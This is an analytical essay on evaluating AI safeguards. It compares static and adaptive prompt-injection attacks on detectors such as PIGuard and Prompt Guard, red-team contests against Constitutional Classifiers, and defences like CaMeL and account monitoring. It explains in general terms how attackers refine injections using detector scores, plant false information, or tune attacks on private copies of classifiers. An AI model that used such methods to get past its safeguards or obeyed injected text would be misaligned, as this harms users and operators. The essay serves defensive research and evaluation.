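With prompt injection, an attacker may learn nothing except whether the planted instruction worked, for example because a payment arrives. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave a simulated attacker only this information. A language model revised each injection up to six times, without knowing which defence it faced. The static comparison was the standard attack from AgentDojo, the set of simulated applications described earlier. These are the success rates against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

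| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard are trained classifiers. DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected text, and DRIFT mainly limits what the agent may do.

PIGuard's perfect result against the static attack was a poor guide to its performance against a new one. It still cut the adaptive attack's success rate by nearly half, from 52.4% without any defence. How much more often the adaptive attack succeeded than the static one also depended on the agent's model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose only from 0% to 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack worked just 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so any detector tested against it on that model alone would have looked excellent.

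Two of the paper's authors helped develop the detector PIGuard. They now warn that a defence can score well on static tests by reacting to superficial features of the standard attacks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap. Static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard and two other defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 50% of cases. This comparison is less fair, because the static attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that were selected for being vulnerable.

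### Learning how the defence reacted

An attacker can find a working attack more efficiently if they know why an attempt failed. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker that learned whether a defence had caught the injection or the model had ignored it, and revised the text accordingly. The attacker was a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The next table averages results over 13 datasets. Its last column gives the system's average score on ordinary tasks when nobody attacks it.

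| Detector | Fixed template | Adaptive attack | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

Attention Tracker almost completely stopped the adaptive attack, but only by blocking most legitimate work too. DataSentinel's result also came partly from false alarms, since Geng and colleagues found that it flagged many harmless long documents. The success rate of an adaptive attack, like a detection rate, is therefore hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

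### Detector scores and a large budget

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the best-known adaptive evaluation, gave the attacker much more help. It tested attacks on 12 published defences, and its team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its internal values. A black-box attacker with scores can send any input and see the probabilities the system computes. A black-box attacker without scores sees only the final reply or decision. At every level, they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power.

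They used three kinds of automated attack, along with human attackers, and chose for each defence a method they expected to work. The table gives the main automated results:

| Kind of defence | Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
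| Separate detectors | ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71–94% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | 76% or more |

The rates aren't comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each developer's own test set-up. For Data Sentinel, for example, the rate is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The attack success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

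All four detectors faced the same set of 80 AgentDojo cases, apart from some that the team excluded for ProtectAI's detector because its false alarms made them impossible. A language model generated and revised the injections, using the detector's score and its decision to block or allow each one. It had up to 800 tries per case. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Detector | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
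|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues write that the rates for Prompt Guard, Model Armor and ProtectAI are above 90%, but they report 90% for Model Armor and ProtectAI in their detailed results.

The paper argues that defences generally look nearly perfect in static tests but fail against adaptive attacks. Among these detectors, only PIGuard fits that description. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the static attack, which was 30% without them. A developer could have discovered that these two were weak in this setting by comparing them with an undefended agent, without testing an adaptive attack.

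PIGuard reduced the search's success by 29 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and by between 26 and 39 points on the other three models. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time both with Prompt Guard and without any defence. However, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if an operator raised its threshold enough to make false alarms acceptable.

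### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see what the agent did with their text but didn't know whether a defence was in place. The team could compare the contestants with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of these within 800 tries, while at least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29.

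The 100% figure pools the attempts of hundreds of people, while the automated search had a single run, so it is fairer to compare the search with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Some people can therefore beat the search, but the results don't show that people generally do.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded was far lower. With Prompt Guard, it ranged from 1.0% to 23.8% across models. On GPT-5 with ProtectAI's detector, it rounds to 0.0%, but it must have been above zero, since contestants reportedly beat every challenge.

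These submission rates can't measure how much a detector helps. In nine of twelve comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard or ProtectAI's detector than without one. A filter that only blocks text is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, contestants reused attacks that had worked on the other version, or shortened successful attacks and resubmitted them because the contest rewarded brevity.

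### Why the detectors missed these attacks

According to Nasr and colleagues, many of the successful injections weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user's instructions. A detector given such text but not its context couldn't flag it without also flagging a lot of ordinary text. The planted line in the meeting notes poses the same problem, because it looked like any other request to send a copy.

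They support this explanation with examples but don't count how many of the successful texts it covers. Their search also included encoded text and other unusual formats, which a detector may miss for different reasons. Two of the 2026 evaluations provide more systematic evidence.

Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much the agent's actions would depend on the material it read. Some requests specified everything, such as changing an address to a given new one. Others left the choice of action open, such as doing everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% on open ones. With ProtectAI's detector, the success rate was more than eleven times as high on open requests as on fully specified ones.

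On an open request, a planted item can look like one more entry on the list, so it needn't contain anything a detector would recognise as an override. But open requests are riskier even without a detector. With none in place, the static attack succeeded on open requests 87.5% of the time, about twice the lowest rate for the other kinds of request. The ratios were larger with detectors, which suggests that the detectors protect open requests least, but the comparison is imperfect because the attacks differed.

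Geng and colleagues tested an attack that contained no instruction and instead planted false information in documents to make the model answer a question wrongly. On the dataset they used, PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed injection template from 68% to 23%. The false information attack succeeded 81% of the time, both with PIGuard and without a defence. PIGuard apparently didn't help because it reacts to text that looks like an instruction.

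PIGuard can fairly be defended as an injection detector that was never meant to check facts. But an attacker who plants false information has the same aim as one who injects instructions, which is to make the system work against its user. Geng and colleagues consider attacks that use false information fundamentally hard to stop, because neither the model nor the detector can verify the information from the text alone.

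### Defences that held up

Some defences did well against adaptive attackers. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict the agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. A fourth system, CaMeL, was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary function on four of the five models. These systems limit what the agent can do after reading a text, whether or not it contains an injection, rather than classifying the text by resemblance. ROPE and the test share some authors, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

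Nasr and colleagues left out one group of such defences, including CaMeL, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the selected cases. They point out that these defences suit only a limited range of tasks. All 12 defences in the study failed, but those 12 didn't include some of the hardest to attack. They also didn't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

*SelfGrader* (2026) describes a newer jailbreak detector that performed steadily against three tools that revise prompts using feedback from the model and the guard. Prompt Guard let through 93% of the attacks from one of these tools. SelfGrader also withstood a random search aimed at the guard itself. These results come from its developers, and earlier work on image classifiers suggests some caution. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen image-classifier defences that had already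 been tested against adaptive attacks by their own developers.

### Broken, cheap to break, or fooled by a proxy

A successful attack can support three claims about a defence: that someone can break it, that breaking it takes few resources, and that it fails because it measures a proxy for malicious intent. The evidence for each claim differs.

The claim that someone can break these detectors is well supported. One genuine success proves it for a given case, and Nasr and colleagues checked their automated successes by hand. The attacker's large budget and access to scores don't weaken the claim, because they affect only how easily the attacker found the successful text. Later studies with other attack methods also got past PIGuard, Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's detector. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers, and PIGuard stopped the static attack completely,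 so the results don't prove that these detectors are useless.

Nasr and colleagues say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break, but their data give some indication. The median successful search against a detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 21 and 46 tries. A computer can easily make that many, but the median excludes failed searches. It also applies only if nobody suspends the attacker's account after, say, the tenth block.

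The 2026 studies make it more plausible that these attacks take little effort or computing power. Ma and colleagues needed six revisions and no detector scores, and Geng and colleagues used a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. PIGuard, Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's detector are also free to download, so an attacker could refine an attack on a private copy, with full access to its scores, and send only the finished version to the real target. Nasr and colleagues' assumption that attackers can see the scores is therefore fairly realistic for those three detectors, but less so for Model Armor, Google's proprietary service. An attack that works on a private copy may still fail against the operator's own model or threshold.

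A high attack success rate doesn't show why a defence failed, so the claim that detectors rely on resemblance to known attacks needs a different kind of evidence. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON don't compare texts with known attacks, and they failed about as badly as the detectors did. An undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time. A search with 800 tries might also find accidental errors in a detector that tracked intent well on nearly all inputs.

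PIGuard performed worse against the adaptive attacks than against the static one, so success against one well-known template is little evidence that a detector will stop other injections. This suggests that detectors rely on resemblance to known attacks. The results on open requests and false information are better evidence, because in those tests the detectors did worst when the attack least resembled an instruction. Neither result shows whether a detector learned the wrong cue or lacked the information to decide. Fomin regards adaptive attacks and his leave-one-dataset-out test as complementary. His test can help identify detectors that learned the wrong cue, because it involves no attacker searching for errors.

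Researchers could test the second possibility by pairing each injection that got past a detector with the same text in a setting where the user had asked for the action. They would then run two versions of the detector, one with access to the user's request and one without. If only the version with access could distinguish the two cases in each pair, many of the misses would be due to missing context. If neither could, the detector would probably have learned the wrong cues, and better training examples might help.

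## What narrows the gap between similarity and intent?

A detector that has learned the wrong cues needs better training examples, and one that lacks context needs more information. Neither change stops attackers from looking for new wording, so operators also update their classifiers after attacks, restrict who can use a model's riskier abilities, and limit what an agent can do after it reads malicious text.

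### Starting from a written policy

Developers usually begin with attacks that someone has already collected. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues instead began with a written policy, or "constitution", that lists classes of forbidden content and permitted content on the same subject. For example, their chemical weapons policy forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explanations of household ones.

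A language model without safety training wrote requests for each class, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filtered out refusals. The team translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate more attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They also added ordinary queries from contractors.

These steps weaken the connection between surface cues and labels. If both classes include chemistry, translations and paraphrases, neither topic nor format predicts the label. Filtering out refusals should also make it harder for a classifier to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Sharma and colleagues didn't test for these shortcuts directly, but they found that more varied transformations generally improved detection. They also consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting false refusals.

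Their system has an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if that probability is too high. On a sample of prompts from human testers, 14% of attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts, probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the safeguards.

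The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, 183 active participants submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, the prototype they tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it impractical to deploy.

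A later version of the classifiers blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. False refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The low refusal rate comes from this later version, while the result from thousands of hours of human testing comes from a different system.

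In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and gave participants an automatic grader, while a real attacker would have to find out by experiment whether an answer was any good. It was harder in that participants had only seven days.

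### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first was their own version of the earlier pair of classifiers, and the last was the system they built for production. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
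|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system costs less to run because an activation probe screens every exchange and sends only about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores for those exchanges. In tests, this combination also caught more jailbreaks than a pair of ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe and the larger classifier make somewhat different mistakes. Both were trained on much the same examples, so a developer can benefit from a second way of representing exchanges without collecting new attacks.

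The reduction in computation is large and fairly certain, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the production system were as easy to break as the first, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments to testers between some of the systems.

They report that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study, which used different classifiers and a different sample. In their own comparison, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two systems in between refused less than the production system.

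No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later defeated deployed classifiers with an automated attack, though it produced very many flagged queries. They recommend monitoring across queries.

These classifiers judge content rather than the sender's intent. This works fairly well for chemical weapons, because few people have a legitimate need for detailed production instructions from a chatbot. It works less well for penetration testing, where a criminal and a professional may ask for the same thing. The results are therefore good evidence for using policy-based training on a narrow and very dangerous subject, but weaker evidence for using it elsewhere.

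### Attacks generated during training

A fixed list of attacks contains disguises that worked against some earlier system. In adversarial training, the developer searches for attacks on the classifier as it currently stands, adds them to the training data with the correct label, retrains, and searches again. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

Σ max_a L(θ, a, y)

where the sum covers the training messages, a is any disguised version of a message, y is the message's label, and L measures the classifier's error. The max picks the disguise that the current classifier handles worst. With a fixed list, the developer chooses the disguises once and never updates the choice.

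In the earlier example of a classifier with two features, attack-like wording appeared in 95 of 100 old attacks and 1 of 100 harmless messages, so its absence reduced the odds of malice about twentyfold. Suppose the developer adds 100 reworded attacks, none of which have that wording. Its absence now reduces the odds by only about half, and the classifier has to rely more on harmful function. The developer should reword harmless messages too, or the classifier could learn to treat the style of the rewording as a sign of malice.

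In image recognition, Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained one network against images altered in a single step. It classified 95.1% of such images correctly, but none of those altered by a stronger search that took many small steps. A second network, trained against the stronger search, classified 45.8% of those images correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network. Both networks trained on newly generated attacks, so the search that generates the attacks must also be good at finding the classifier's weaknesses.

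Defining what the search may change is harder for text than for images. An image with slightly altered pixels still shows the same object, but a request may lose its harmful purpose when it is reworded. If the developer still labels it malicious, the classifier learns to block harmless text.

The results for language models are mixed. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that trained the model itself on attacks, and all three nearly always failed. DataSentinel's developers trained their detector against injections optimised to evade it. It withstood Geng and colleagues' adaptive attack better than PIGuard or Prompt Guard did, partly because it raised many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues generated training attacks from descriptions of known techniques, so their data covers many versions of those techniques but may not cover a new one.

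### Updating after an attack

If some attacks will always succeed, the operator can try to make each one work for only a short time. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues had a language model generate many variants of each new jailbreak they observed, then used the variants to update the defence in five ways.

The best of the five methods retrained an input classifier. After it had seen one example of each strategy, attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks similar to the examples and more than 15 on less similar ones. If 30% of attacks in each group had worked before, fewer than about 0.13% of the similar ones and 2% of the less similar ones would work afterwards. The method therefore helps against variations of the examples as well as exact copies. But it helps less as attacks become less similar to the examples, and a new strategy has to succeed at least once before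 the operator can collect an example.

Updating a classifier quickly also gives attackers less reason to search for jailbreaks. The one high-risk attack on Cunningham and colleagues' production system took 30 hours to find. If the operator noticed it and updated the classifier within a day, the attacker would have spent longer finding the jailbreak than using it, but if the update took three months, the search would have been worth the effort.

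Operators sometimes learn about a jailbreak late, and they can be slow to act on a report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. He adds that companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own timelines and don't guarantee a fix. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, so he has experience with the process and an interest in changing it.

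Companies can also warn each other. According to testimony by Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, runs a private channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats. This could help a company block a jailbreak before anyone uses it on that company's model. Because the channel is private, outsiders can't easily judge how much it helps.

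### Guards that read the policy

Guards such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard apply a written policy directly, so they don't have to infer the rule from examples that may not match it. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for Claude Fable 5, for example, permits ordinary debugging but forbids debugging malware. A classifier may react to words common to both, while a reasoning guard can examine what the code does before applying the rule.

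Some rules also depend on facts outside the text. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but to let it search for those they can. The right decision about a request can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model. Developers can update a written policy the same day, but someone still has to find out what the new model can do.

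There is less evidence for these guards than for Constitutional Classifiers. In the tests described earlier, judges were sensitive to the wording of their instructions and to attackers' claims that a text was safe.

A reasoning guard may be most useful for rechecking messages that a faster classifier has flagged. But in that setup, it never receives the attacks that the classifier misses.

### Using evidence about the account

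Because automated attacks can trigger many flags, an operator can learn more from an account's record than from any single message. If the classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary messages, as in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, someone who sends 1,000 of them will get 0.5 flags on average. If false alarms were independent, only about one such person in 5,800 would get five or more. An attacker who needs hundreds of failed attempts would stand out.

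False alarms cluster among certain users. A chemist whose work triggers flags on 1% of messages would have about ten flags after 1,000 messages, so an automatic ban after five would mostly punish people for their occupation. A reviewer could compare the flagged messages, since the chemist's questions will probably vary while an attacker repeats one request in different words. Account monitoring also does little if the attacker can keep opening new accounts.

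An operator can monitor a request instead of just allowing or blocking it, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Fable 5's safeguards have all three options. Monitoring a borderline request avoids refusing a legitimate user and keeps a record in case later requests make the purpose clearer. But if the first answer is already dangerous, banning the user afterwards is too late.

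Verified access makes it harder to return under a new name, and can separate groups in which the same request has different risks. Take 1,000 people who send the same request, 30 of whom will misuse the answer. Suppose that 500 of the 970 others get verified, along with one of the 30, and that one misuse does as much damage as 50 wrongful refusals:

| Rule | Misuses | Wrongful refusals | Weighted total |
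|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everyone | 30 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 970 | 970 |
| Allow verified users only | 1 | 470 | 520 |

Verification helps a great deal in this example without any improvement in the classifier, but the benefit depends on keeping attackers out. If 10 of the 30 attackers got verified, the total would be 970, no better than blocking everyone. Even if none did, the rule would refuse 470 people who have good reasons for asking, such as students and independent researchers who can't prove their credentials.

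Developers began applying this idea to cybersecurity in 2026. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic uses two levels of safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected to block high-risk work such as penetration testing until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

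These restrictions harm security as well as convenience. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders should be able to use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. A strict rule that delays defenders until attackers have an equally capable model from another source could leave everyone worse off.

### Limiting what an injection can do

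An operator can defend against prompt injection by limiting what an agent does, without deciding whether each document is malicious. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the meeting notes, which contain the planted line asking for a copy to go to an unfamiliar address. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

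1. One language model receives the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, summarise them, show the user the summary. It never receives the contents of the notes.
2. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before any action, it checks whether the rules allow that action with that data.

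The planted line can influence the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step for sending a copy. The protection doesn't depend on how the line is worded, so an attacker gains nothing by making it look more ordinary.

The case is harder if the user asks the agent to send the notes to an address listed in them. The program now has a step for sending, and the address comes from a document that an attacker may have changed. The software can detect this from its record of where the data came from, but someone has to decide in advance whether to block the action, allow it or ask the user. If the software asks too often, users may approve everything.

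CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Ma and colleagues' adaptive tests showed the same trade-off between protection and ordinary function. Open-ended requests are a particular problem, because a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list wants the list to determine the agent's actions.

The design also doesn't protect the summary. If an attacker plants a false date in the notes, the second model may repeat it, and rules about tools won't prevent that. This kind of protection also can't stop a harmful request from the user, because the system treats the user's request as trusted.

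### Measuring the cost of a break

A detection rate on a fixed list doesn't show how hard an attacker would have to work to get past a classifier. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average cost of a first success is

c / p

If each attempt costs an attacker $5 and works 1% of the time, a successful attack costs $500 on average. Attackers care about this cost, and the operator can raise it without stopping every attack, either by making attempts less likely to work or by making each one more expensive.

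*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release, gives such costs for four models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five risk areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
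|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The differences between the models are too large to be due to chance in the sample. The last two costs are what FAR.AI spent without finding a universal jailbreak, so they don't establish the minimum cost of finding one. If finding one cost $5,000 on average, a search with independent attempts would still have about a 6% chance of spending $14,200 and finding nothing. A search with new techniques could also cost much less. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor and says that passing it doesn't make a model secure.

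*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that the security of the ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest capable models that attackers can reach. An attacker who wants an answer that any of the four models could give has little reason to spend thousands of dollars breaking the strongest one.

The number of attempts matters as much as the money. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that one attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Over ten independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 44% and a 13% chance, respectively, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

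None of these measures accounts for the risk that the attacker will be banned. A developer could also report how many flags an attacker triggers before the first success, and across how many accounts. An attack that costs $60 and triggers 2,000 flags may be less dangerous than one that costs $600 and triggers two.

### Severity and a moving baseline

Some successful jailbreaks matter far more than others. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack capabilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives four scores from 0 to 3:

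- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- capability scope, or how many types of work it unlocks
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

The first two measure severity and the others measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. The Forum invited comments on this version, 1.0, until 21 December and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

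Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July and illustrated it with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell just before its disclosure would have been severe, because in this hypothetical case no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now provide no capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. Identical outputs can therefore get different ratings, which makes sense for estimating harm but makes safeguards hard to compare over time.

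### Could the new measures become targets?

This has already happened in one of the tests. Sharma and colleagues graded answers by counting how many expected details they contained, and paid testers based on these scores. They found that the most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, either with very long answers that picked up points or by rewording questions to seem harmless. In the team's view, many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

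This explanation is more convincing for the long answers than for the reworded questions. An attacker exploits a classifier that measures resemblance by rewording a question while keeping its purpose. If the answer still contained half of the dangerous details, the grader was right to count it. Only someone who could judge how useful the answers were could tell how many were real classifier failures.

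Cunningham and colleagues measure high-risk attacks per thousand attempts, a rate that falls if testers send more worthless attempts, even if the classifier stays the same. The number of hours testers need for a first success depends on their skill and pay. A company could make its classifier look better by recruiting many beginners, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did so.

A developer can raise the cost on FAR.AI's leaderboard by training against the 60 published techniques. That would be a real improvement, because attackers use published techniques too, but the leaderboard would be a poorer guide to the cost of a new attack. FAR.AI also tests many developers' models before release, so some developers may already have fixed weaknesses that its methods tend to find.

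Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it gets new attacks from public competitions. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything can't score well. But four of the index's five tests are public, so contamination and training to the test remain possible.

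Severity ratings create incentives too, particularly if a high rating obliges a company to act quickly. The company can lower the rating by fixing the jailbreak, or by arguing that attackers could already get the same result elsewhere. That argument becomes easier to make as competitors release capable models with weaker safeguards.
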